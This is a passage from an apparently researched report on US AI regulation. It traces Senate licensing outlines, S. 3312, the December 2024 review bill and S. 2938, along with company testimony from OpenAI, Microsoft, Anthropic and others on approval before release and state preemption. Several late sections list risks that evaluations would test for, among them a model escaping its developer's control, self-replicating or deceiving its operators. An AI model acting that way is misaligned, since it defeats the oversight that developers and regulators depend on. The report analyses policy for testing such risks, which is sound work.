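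Under that approach, a hospital's diagnostic system or a self-driving car might need certification, but the general model underneath would not. This was close to what IBM had asked for in May. Dally did not propose a licence for frontier models. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality," arguing that people decide how much power to give a program. For any critical application, he would keep a human between the model's output and the possible harm.

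That safeguard works for a system that recommends opening a dam, because an engineer can refuse, but it does less to stop a person who wants to cause harm and asks a model for help with a weapon. Amodei had warned the subcommittee about this danger in July, and Dally offered no specific remedy for it in his testimony.

He also warned that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" and that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Both statements weakened the case for licensing, since a licence matters only if developers can't easily avoid it by going elsewhere. They also suited Nvidia's interest in selling chips abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department had restricted exports of the company's most advanced chips to China, and the senators' outline called for more such controls. Altman, by contrast, had told the same subcommittee in May that American influence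 over the supply of advanced chips could help bring other countries into negotiations.

On the day of the hearing, Nvidia joined seven other companies, including IBM, Adobe and Salesforce, in supporting the voluntary White House commitments that a first group of companies had made in July. Nvidia said these included testing AI products before deployment and protecting models against cyberattacks and insider threats.

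Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the senators that audits, assessments and certifications were "half measures," necessary but too easy for industry to reduce to box-checking. He wanted outright bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition, and firm duties of loyalty and care. Senator Kennedy, by contrast, doubted that Congress was ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose," and preferred to start with a small measure requiring disclosure of AI-generated content. Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to pass legislation by the end of 2023. He and Hawley never introduced a bill to create the licensing regime, and when they returned to frontier models in 2025, they proposed mandatory evaluation instead.

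The day after the hearing, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting with Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and other executives. Schumer told reporters that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. The question was so broad that supporters and opponents of licensing could both say yes.

### Would licences protect the companies already in the lead?

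Marcus had raised the risk of regulatory capture in May. Over the following months, people with a financial or professional stake in open AI development used that risk to argue directly against licensing. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did so in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old comparison to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from the ban. He argued that some people sincerely feared AI, while certain chief executives stood to make money from rules that would create a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competition.

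Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research would be counterproductive, and he accused advocates of such rules of seeking regulatory capture in the name of safety. This was his own opinion and may have been sharper than Meta's official view, but it fitted the company's strategy of publishing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, published a joint statement in October 2023, signed by LeCun and many open-source developers, which warned that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power and hurt competition.

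The economic argument is that the fixed costs of licensing weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in lawyers, testing and staff, whatever the size of the applicant. That adds 5 percent to the budget of a company spending $100 million on a model, but more than triples the budget of a start-up spending $2 million. Delay has a similar effect, because an established company can live on its existing products during a three-month review, while a start-up with four months of cash probably can't.

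Open-source developers also objected to licensing because they could not monitor or withdraw a model once others had copied its weights. If a licence required monitoring after release, as Smith suggested it might, an open model could fail the condition however safe it was. Blumenthal and Hawley had seen this lack of control as a danger, and had written to Zuckerberg in June 2023 to ask how Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked.

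Supporters of licensing replied that a high enough threshold would exempt small firms. That depends on the proposal. The objection was strong against the 2023 outline, which had no threshold and would have covered some quite small companies because it included facial recognition.

A line at 10²⁶ training operations, which senators adopted in 2024, answers it much better. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip at the time, could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and developers typically got perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours:

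10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 69 million hours

At $2 an hour, the rental cost comes to roughly $140 million, not including researchers' pay, and a company that can afford that can also afford a licence.

Even Meta's open models would have fallen below the threshold at first. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the threshold. Meta's objection therefore made more sense as a concern about its next models than about those it had already released.

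The reply is only a partial answer, because it covers start-ups that build small models but not those that build on another company's large open model. The second group depends on that model remaining available. If a licensing requirement stopped Meta from publishing a model above the threshold, the small firms that would have adapted it would also lose out, even if they never applied for a licence themselves.

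### S. 3312 and the Future of AI Innovation Act

Other senators preferred to regulate without a licence. In November 2023 John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312), which sorted AI systems by use. Organisations using AI to make decisions about housing, jobs, credit or health care would report their safety plans to the Commerce Department. Those using it in critical infrastructure, criminal justice or biometric identification would assess the risks at least 30 days before making a system public, and later self-certify that it met federal testing standards. The Commerce Secretary could not block a release because of what a risk report contained. The report was due up to 90 days after the assessment, so it could arrive two months after the launch. Fines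 would be $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and only an intentional violation could lead to a ban on deployment. For a general-purpose chatbot, the bill would have required little beyond telling website users that AI had produced what they saw.

In April 2024, two groups of senators put forward opposite plans for frontier models within a few days of each other. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published an outline that would require a licence for each model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order had used the same threshold to require developers to report on their largest models. The licences would come in tiers, so a developer might be allowed to publish the weights of a low-risk model but have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. This plan handled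 open-source models more carefully than the 2023 outline did, because the government would decide whether a model's weights could be published before copies spread.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, would have written the US AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI) into law, but would not have required AI companies to get licences. The institute would have developed tests and standards and worked with companies that chose to take part. The bill would have made it harder for a later administration to close the institute, but would not have given the institute the power to demand access to a model or block its release.

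OpenAI endorsed the bill by name in July 2024, together with two others on AI education and research computing. In October, more than sixty companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to make the institute permanent before the end of the year. Signing that letter shows support for the bill's central provision, but not necessarily for its whole text. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release, so the bill would have secured an arrangement they already had.

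The federal bill on frontier testing that OpenAI endorsed in 2024 did not require developers to submit their models and included no power to stop a model. The endorsement does not show that OpenAI had dropped licensing, because supporting voluntary testing in 2024 is compatible with wanting a licence for more powerful systems later, which is what Altman had asked for. The Senate Commerce Committee approved both this bill and S. 3312 at the end of July 2024, but neither became law.

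### OpenAI's appeal to Washington

In August 2024, California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that month to state senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, to oppose it. Kwon argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models because the most serious risks concerned national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation.

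A company can hold that view in good faith, because the federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that such testing needs. The argument is also convenient when Congress shows no sign of acting. A federal bill on those risks appeared four months later, and the company's response to it is the way to tell whether it held the view in good faith.

### The bill of December 2024

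Romney and his three colleagues, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned their April outline into the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act and introduced it on December 19. The bill replaced the licence with a government review, after which an official could forbid deployment.

| | September 2023 outline | April 2024 outline | December 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
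| Models covered | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Models above 10²⁶ operations that are general-purpose or built for dangerous fields | The same, if accessible to US users |
| Form of control | Licence tied to the company's safety programmes | Tiered licence for each model | Review, with a power to prohibit deployment |
| Who decides | A new independent body | Left open, with four options | An under secretary of commerce |
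| Open-weight release | Not addressed | Allowed for models in a low-risk tier | Counts as deployment and faces the same review |

A licence requirement and a power to prohibit have different effects when the government does nothing. An applicant for a licence has to wait for an answer. Under the December bill, the under secretary "may" open a review but does not have to, and a developer that gave notice and heard nothing back would not need anyone's consent. If the office were short-staffed, the April plan would slow companies down, while the December bill would let more models through.

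The bill would give the job to a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with an authorised budget of $50 million. The President would choose its head, who would need national security experience and Senate confirmation. The office would work with the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies, all of which had more expertise than Commerce in weapons and classified threats.

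Within a year, the office would design an evaluation for developers to run on their own models. It would first establish how far a person could get towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model, then measure how much further the model could take them. If the model corrected the mistakes that usually defeat an amateur, rather than only repeating what is in a library, it would add a great deal, and the reviewers would ask whether the developer's safeguards were enough.

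Officials could not require tests for any other kind of risk. Of the three abilities Altman had raised in May 2023, they could require tests of whether a model could help with new biological agents, but not whether it could copy itself onto outside computers or manipulate people. The limit gave companies some assurance that a safety review wouldn't expand to cover political bias or jobs. It also meant that the office could not stop a model because it might escape its developer's control, unless that risk took the form of one of the listed threats.

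Long before releasing a model, while still training it, developers would have to follow federal standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm, and for protecting the weights from theft. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have to check the identity of foreign customers. Owners of any data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations a second would have to report its location. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. Smith had asked for something similar in his testimony, but he also wanted data centres to be licensed. The rule on customer checks would have applied to Nvidia's sales.

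A foreign laboratory could have avoided the bill's requirements by keeping its model out of the United States, but publishing the weights online would have made them available to Americans, even if the laboratory didn't intend that. The bill's compute threshold left a larger gap. On December 26, a week after the senators introduced the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled leading American models on many tests. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That amounts to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, around one-thirtieth of the threshold.

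The bill covers a model that "is accessible to users in the United States," yet the review is supposed to come before release, when the public has no access. The sponsors presumably meant to include models that a company planned to offer, since the definition of a developer includes anyone starting a training run, but a court would have had to decide. That definition also includes anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, so the open-source developers' fear was justified on this point. A ten-person start-up that adapted a large open model and offered the result to customers could have owed the government an evaluation, although the sponsors stated in the bill that new requirements should not keep new entrants out.

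The appeals process was more complete than anything Altman had described. If the under secretary prohibited a model, the company would get an explanation and technical feedback. It could then fix the problem and ask for a second review, which would have priority, or ask the Secretary of Commerce to overrule the decision. Each stage could last 90 days, and the results of each review were due within five days after that. A company that went through both reviews and then appealed could wait as long as 280 days, not counting its own work between stages. The first 90 days would start only when the under secretary accepted the company's notice, so a dispute over missing paperwork could lengthen the wait. The bill did not create a special right to sue, though a company could probably have sued under ordinary administrative law.

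The bill set prison terms for knowingly deploying a prohibited model and civil fines of up to $1 million a day for any breach, such as missing a report or neglecting a security standard. Developers, chip sellers and cloud companies were all liable for these fines.

The bill also did not address preemption, which left California and other states free to pass their own laws. OpenAI had told Wiener that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier models. This bill covered only those risks, and it imposed binding duties without giving companies any relief from state law. An endorsement from OpenAI would therefore have shown that the company wanted the federal safeguards for their own sake.

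The views of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta on the bill are unknown, as are their views on the April outline. Nobody had to testify on the bill the way Smith and Dally had in 2023, and the companies had little reason to take a position with the Congress about to end. The bill lapsed on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after its introduction, and Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

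## January to August 2025: company testimony on approval before release and on a single national rule

Seventeen days after the December 2024 Senate bill lapsed, Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked the executive order that required developers to report on their largest models. On the same day, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at solving problems step by step. In February, the new administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

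### The March submissions

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed that developers work with federal officials on a "purely voluntary and optional basis." A participating company would deal with one office in the Commerce Department, perhaps a remodelled AI Safety Institute. It would keep officials informed about its models' risks and abilities, and could test models at secure federal sites. In return, it would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability, including an exemption from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, though California's governor had vetoed it the previous September. He added in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

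This plan would not require developers to submit models for testing or let officials stop a release. Companies that joined would be exempt from the state rules without taking on a federal duty in their place. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 on the ground that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, but seven months later it asked the federal government for a partnership instead.

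Lehane's main reason was China. He wrote that DeepSeek showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing," and that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He also counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, but that figure covers AI-related bills of every kind, so it doesn't show how many would have affected the training or release of a frontier model. The enforcement argument is stronger, but it also applies to federal duties, including the licence Altman proposed in 2023.

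Anthropic also wanted federal testing. In its submission of March 6, it urged the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up the government's ability to test American and foreign models for national security risks. It didn't ask for relief from state law in exchange. But a better ability to test models wouldn't necessarily give the government the power to make developers pass a test before release, a requirement Amodei had recommended to the Senate in 2023.

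Google wanted the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development," TechTarget reported. It also opposed transparency rules that would make developers reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards. Lehane asked for strong protection for any information companies shared with officials, and did not propose requiring companies to publish it. Meta also wanted the administration to block state AI laws, the New York Times reported that month. Three large developers had therefore asked for preemption, and the two companies whose chief executives had recommended mandatory testing in 2023 were no longer asking for it.

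### What Altman called "disastrous"

On May 8, Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith testified before the Senate Commerce Committee with Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator, the head of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opened by praising the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s. He complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported a friendlier version of Biden's approach, with a testing regime and official guidance.

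In the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported that he had called prior approval of models by the government disastrous. This is close to what he said but omits "heavy handed," and it is easier to agree that a heavy-handed process would do harm than that any approval process would.

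Cruz had also mixed different kinds of rules together when he introduced the question, saying that "standards" was often a code word for regulation and that SB 1047 would have created a California "DMV for AI model registration." The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed did not require developers to get state approval for their models. The EU's AI Act also does not require developers of general-purpose models to get official approval before release, though it does require documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessments. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, spoke next and said he didn't think any senator on the committee was proposing "European style preapproval."

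Altman was condemning a hypothetical system described by an opponent of it, not a bill. He could have distinguished it from a narrow licence for the most capable models, but he didn't. Most of his answer was about other obstacles, such as limits on training data and the difficulty of building data centres and making chips. He ended by saying he was "nervous about standards being set too early" and that government could adopt standards once industry had worked out what they should be.

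Schatz then asked, "Are you saying that self-regulation is sufficient at the current moment?" Altman said no and added that "some policy is good." But he thought policy could easily go too far, and said he had become more afraid of that as he "learned more about how the world works." This was the closest he came to explaining a change of mind, but he was talking about regulation in general, and neither he nor any senator mentioned his 2023 licensing proposal at that point.

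| Subject | Altman in 2023 | Altman on May 8, 2025 | Do the positions conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A model must pass tests, and an agency can revoke the developer's licence | A "heavy handed prior approval" process would be "disastrous" | Yes, unless he meant only a broad or slow process |
| Safety standards | An agency enforces them | Industry works them out, then government may adopt them | Largely, though he might still accept enforcement later |
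| Outside testing | Independent audits as part of the law | Voluntary outside evaluations are valuable | No, but he no longer asked for a duty |
| Self-regulation | Not enough | Not enough | No |
| State laws | No request to override them | One light-touch federal framework | No |

The first row matters most, and the timing makes it harder to reconcile. In 2023 Altman proposed licences only for systems approaching artificial general intelligence. In his prepared statement for the 2025 hearing, he wrote that he was confident such systems would arrive during Trump's time in office, which put the models he had wanted to license less than four years away. He mentioned OpenAI's own testing and transparency in the statement, but not a licence.

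Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, later asked Altman in writing whether the government should ban AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. In 2023 Altman had suggested persuasion as a possible trigger for requiring a licence. In his reply to Wicker, he described OpenAI's guardrails and its published rules for how its models should behave, but didn't address a ban or any other legal limit.

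### Smith's two answers

Smith reversed himself at least as sharply. In 2023 he had wanted frontier models to pass through a licensing "gate" before release. When Cruz asked him about prior approval, Smith said he agreed with Altman and warned senators to be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements including at state levels," which he said would slow innovation.

Near the end of the hearing, however, Smith said it would help the industry if the federal government could lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews and the like." This is compatible with his earlier answer, because a review need not include the power to block a release. Together, the two answers suggest that Microsoft would accept federal review of a model before launch, but it is unclear whether the company would accept a federal decision to block the release. Smith also told Senator John Hickenlooper, a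 Colorado Democrat, that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which decided whether a model was safe to release. Outsiders could not enforce this internal check.

Su endorsed Altman's comments in a single sentence, and Intrator, answering a different question, said that a patchwork of rules would cause friction. Cruz overstated the record a little when he later told Fox Business that all four witnesses had agreed that a heavy-handed approach would be disastrous (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

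### Standards and voluntary tests

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked the witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three said yes. Smith added that standards usually begin elsewhere and then go to NIST for adoption. He later argued that the United States had lost influence over privacy rules by never passing a national privacy law, leaving Europe to write the rules most American companies now follow.

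In written answers after the hearing, Altman was more supportive of NIST. He wanted it to improve the science of measuring what models can do and to help align different countries' risk frameworks, so that American products could reach new markets. He called OpenAI's work with the AI Safety Institute a good model for "a voluntary partnership."

Hickenlooper asked whether independent evaluations by qualified evaluators, "done voluntarily," could help confirm a company's own tests. Altman said they were already an important part of OpenAI's process and had found problems that its staff missed. His answer is evidence for outside testing but doesn't settle whether it should be compulsory, because a company that values outside testers can still choose which ones to invite, what they see and whether to act on what they find.

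### China and the cost of delay

Altman objected most clearly to approval before release when Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI often had to announce at launch that a new product was not available in the EU, because of the "long process before a model can go out," and that users there could end up months behind. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so most of the delays he had seen by May must have come from privacy law, other European rules or the companies' own caution.

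Even a short delay worried people because senators estimated the American lead over China in months. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, put it at about six months, and Schmitt thought it might be two to six months for language models. A first review under the December 2024 bill could take up to 90 days, which is half of a six-month lead and longer than a two-month one.

But that arithmetic assumes a company stops improving its technology while it waits. Reviewing a finished model would delay sales and user feedback, but the company's researchers could keep working on the next one. Requiring permission before training would damage the lead more.

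Smith thought adoption abroad would decide the race, since 78 percent of people live outside the United States and China. He cited Huawei, which sold Chinese telecoms equipment across the developing world, as proof that the first supplier in a market is hard to displace. This is a serious argument against delay, but it applies less to a law like the December 2024 bill, which covered models accessible to American users. An American developer might have been able to launch in India during the review at home, although few would want to sell abroad a product their own government had not yet cleared.

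The witnesses disagreed about how close China was to catching up. Altman told Cruz that DeepSeek was "not a huge deal," two months after OpenAI had cited it as evidence that the US lead was shrinking. He may have meant that DeepSeek's app wasn't overtaking ChatGPT, which he went on to say, but a senator would be much more alarmed by OpenAI's earlier statement than by his.

### The ten-year freeze

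Lummis asked Altman what a patchwork of state rules would do to American competitiveness. "I think it would be quite bad," he said. He found it hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of regulations, and preferred "one Federal framework that is light touch." No witness disagreed. Intrator said a company might invest a huge sum in a data centre and then find that a new state law prevented it from fully using the site.

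Cruz's last question was whether the witnesses would support "a 10-year learning period on states issuing comprehensive AI regulation," or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me." Su and Intrator also favoured a federal approach. Smith said yes and added that the country needed time to work out the details. Because Cruz had offered two options in one question, a favourable answer did not necessarily endorse the learning period, and only Smith's comes close to doing so.

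Three days later, House Republicans published a provision of their budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The provision applied well beyond frontier developers, to state rules on matters such as automated hiring, and it did not replace those rules with federal duties. The House passed the budget bill by a single vote on May 22.

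Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes measures with no real effect on federal money. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to hold off on regulating AI only if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians, negotiated a five-year version with him at the end of June and then abandoned it. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

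Cruz himself voted to remove the freeze, so the vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. It does show that the freeze had lost its sponsors' support once the compromise collapsed. Some Republicans objected to the loss of state powers, and many Democrats objected to the lack of any federal protection.

The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year freeze. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that guidance and regulation were part of advancing the field, and that statements about having no regulation would hold it back. His remarks weren't company policy, but they show that not everyone senior at Microsoft agreed with the lobbying. OpenAI's requests in March and May fitted the purpose of the freeze, though Lehane's narrower plan offered relief only from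 state rules on frontier model security, and only to companies that worked with the government.

### Anthropic asks for disclosure

Anthropic opposed the freeze. In a New York Times essay on June 5, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument." He sympathized with worries about inconsistent state laws and competition with China, but thought AI was changing too fast to bar states from regulating it for ten years. Without a federal plan, he argued, states would be unable to act and no national policy would protect the public if something went wrong.

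Amodei and Smith differ mainly on what Congress would have done during a pause on state laws. Smith expected the pause to let the federal government take the lead. Amodei's argument is stronger if Congress is slow, and by mid-2025 Congress had spent two years producing outlines and bills on frontier models without passing any. A pause would also have removed one of the industry's main reasons to want a federal law, because companies would already have had relief from state laws.

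Amodei proposed that Congress require frontier developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, and what they did to make a model safe before release. Under his proposal, states could pass similar, narrow rules in the meantime, which a federal standard could later supersede. He therefore did not oppose preemption as long as it came with a federal requirement.

On July 7 Anthropic published a fuller version, which it said could work at the federal, state or international level. Covered developers would write and publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including models helping people with weapons and models causing harm by acting against their developers' intentions. They would also publish a summary of their tests when they released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, which would give legal protection to employees who exposed it. To spare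 small firms, Anthropic suggested thresholds such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. A threshold based on money is easier to check than one based on compute, but it could miss a capable laboratory that spends little and gives its models away.

The proposal would require disclosure but no licence. A developer would have to report bad test results truthfully, but no one could stop it from releasing the model. The rule Amodei recommended in 2023 would have required the model to pass safety tests before release.

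Anthropic had also moved to supporting a milder duty, though it opposed the freeze. It argued that rigid government standards were a bad idea because methods for evaluating models could become outdated within months. In 2023, Amodei had treated the immaturity of testing as a reason to fund better tests. The company also said that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, already had similar practices. A law would therefore have required little change from them at first, and would mainly have stopped them from dropping those practices under commercial pressure.

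OpenAI got part of what it had asked for in March when the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June and made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing. Congress had not granted the relief from state law that OpenAI had also requested, so on August 12 Lehane wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a transparency bill for frontier developers. He suggested that California treat developers as meeting its requirements if they had signed either the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. OpenAI had signed an agreement with the institute a year earlier, so under this proposal it could have met the state's requirements without taking on any new duty.

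## September to December 2025: the Hawley and Blumenthal bill for evaluation before deployment

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. In place of the licence at the centre of their 2023 outline, the bill would require every developer of a very large model to join a testing programme at the Energy Department. The department would also advise Congress on permanent rules. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, the first report on the bill, presented it as evidence that members of both parties still wanted to act on AI's biggest risks, while the White House warned that regulation could hamper competition with China.

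The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, had attacked prior approval in May. The bill did not advance further in 2025, but its sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026.

### Who would have to take part

The U.S. Senate bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how much its developer earns, so a start-up that trained one such model would have the same duties as Google. The definition of a developer also includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system. A small company that adapted a large open model might therefore have to join the evaluation program, depending on whether a court considered its changes substantial. The December 2024 bill was broader on this point because it covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model.

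Under the bill, deploying a model means releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving people access to it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights. A company's internal use of its own model does not count. Because selling access is a continuing activity, the rule would also apply to covered models already on the market when the bill became law.

The bill's definitions make it unclear whether the Energy Secretary could demand information about a model still in training. A developer can be someone "taking steps to initiate a training run," but a covered system is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an unfinished model may not have reached that total.

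### What the Energy Department would do with the models

The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. It would use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers to try to get past each model's safeguards. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders. The Secretary could ask for a model's code, training data, weights and design details, as well as the software through which people use it. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers had found.

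The testers would look beyond the weapons and cyber risks in the December 2024 bill. They would also test for a model escaping its developer's control or deceiving its operators, a foreign adversary turning a model into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets."

A red team can check in a laboratory whether a model lies to its operators, but it can't observe the model eroding a labour market, because that depends on how many employers buy the model and what they do with it. The department would need economists and data from after release to assess that harm, and the bill provides for neither.

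Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, then update it every year until the programme expired after seven years. If the department took the full 90 days to get started, the first plan would be based on at most nine months of testing. The bill itself requires no licence, but the plan "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, which would put licensing before Congress again. The Secretary would also suggest ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud services automatically, and say whether the work needed a new agency.

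The department would also prepare for artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. If such a system seemed likely to arise, the options the department gave Congress would include "potential nationalization."

Congress would have to pass another law before the programme could become a regulatory effort, so Chemical Facility Security News went too far in predicting that it was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort." But a company deciding whether to support the bill could reasonably see it as a first step towards a licence.

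### Approval before release, or a duty to take part?

Press accounts disagreed about what developers would have to do before releasing a model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a ban on releasing a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, with fines for operating "without government clearance." PYMNTS also wrote that developers would have to meet criteria set by the programme, but FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* said they would have to take part and provide information on request.

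One sentence in the bill bars anyone from deploying a covered system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)." Subsection (a) requires only that developers participate in the programme and give the Secretary materials on request. Permission to deploy therefore depends on the developer's cooperation, not on how the model performs.

Under the bill, a developer can release a model even if testers find that it gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon, as long as the developer has joined the programme and delivered the model's weights and training data when the Secretary requested them. A developer that refuses to share its training data can't lawfully release even a harmless model.

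FedScoop's account is therefore closer to the text. The bill makes evaluation mandatory but doesn't require approval before release. The senators' publicity may have caused some of the confusion. Axios described a memo from their offices which said that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements, and a reader could easily take "requirements" to mean safety standards. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) said that developers would have to submit product information before deployment. That overstates the duty, since developers only have to submit what the Secretary requests.

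Two gaps in the bill could still make it work more like an approval system. It doesn't define "participate," so the department might argue that a developer hasn't participated until the tests are over and the report is finished. A company could challenge that in court, where judges have had to interpret unclear statutes without deferring to the agency since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. The bill also doesn't limit how many requests the Secretary can make or how late they can come. A request for more data just before a launch could delay it until the company responded.

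The bill also sets no starting date for the developers' duties, so those duties would begin on enactment, up to three months before there was a programme to join. On a strict reading, nobody could sell a covered model during that time. A court would probably reject a rule that companies could not obey, but their lawyers would still want Congress to fix the wording.

The fine applies to refusing to cooperate as well as to an unlawful release, so a company could owe at least $1 million a day for a model it had never released. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, more than twice the roughly $140 million it cost in 2024 to rent the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The bill sets no maximum fine and, unlike the December 2024 bill, provides no appeal, though a company could presumably contest a fine in court.

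### How it compares with Altman's 2023 proposal

The bill is weaker than the plan Altman gave Senator Kennedy in May 2023 in most of the ways that would affect a launch.

| Item | Altman's proposal, May 2023 | S. 2938 | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Preferably capability; compute would be easier, with a line that moves | 10²⁶ operations, unless Congress approves a change | Depends on the model |
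| Safety standards | Specific tests that a model must pass | None at first; the Secretary recommends some to Congress | Altman's |
| Outside testing | Independent audits against fixed thresholds | Government tests, with outside assessors where feasible | S. 2938 on access, Altman's on consequences |
| Power to refuse | An agency grants or denies a licence | None over a developer that cooperates | Altman's |
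| Power to withdraw | An agency can revoke the licence | Sales are unlawful only while the developer fails to cooperate | Altman's |

The threshold would have met Altman's condition that licences apply only to future systems. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but outside researchers estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the bill would have exempted GPT-4 but covered much larger successors.

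In his prepared statement, Altman had suggested that a broad range of experts and organizations write the safety standards and update them regularly. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary would base proposed standards on test results and send them to Congress, and no model could fail the tests until Congress acted. Altman had wanted much firmer limits than S. 2938, which would forbid neither software with certain capabilities nor the harmful acts themselves. When Ossoff asked him at the 2023 hearing whether the law should forbid such software or only the acts, Altman said, "Well, I think both," according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

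The bill's tests were similar to those Altman had described. The Secretary would have to report on self-replication, the example Altman gave Kennedy, according to the transcript Hendrix published. Altman also wrote in his prepared statement that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had done a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could take certain actions on its own. Loss of control, which the December 2024 bill had largely left out, was also a main subject of testing in S. 2938.

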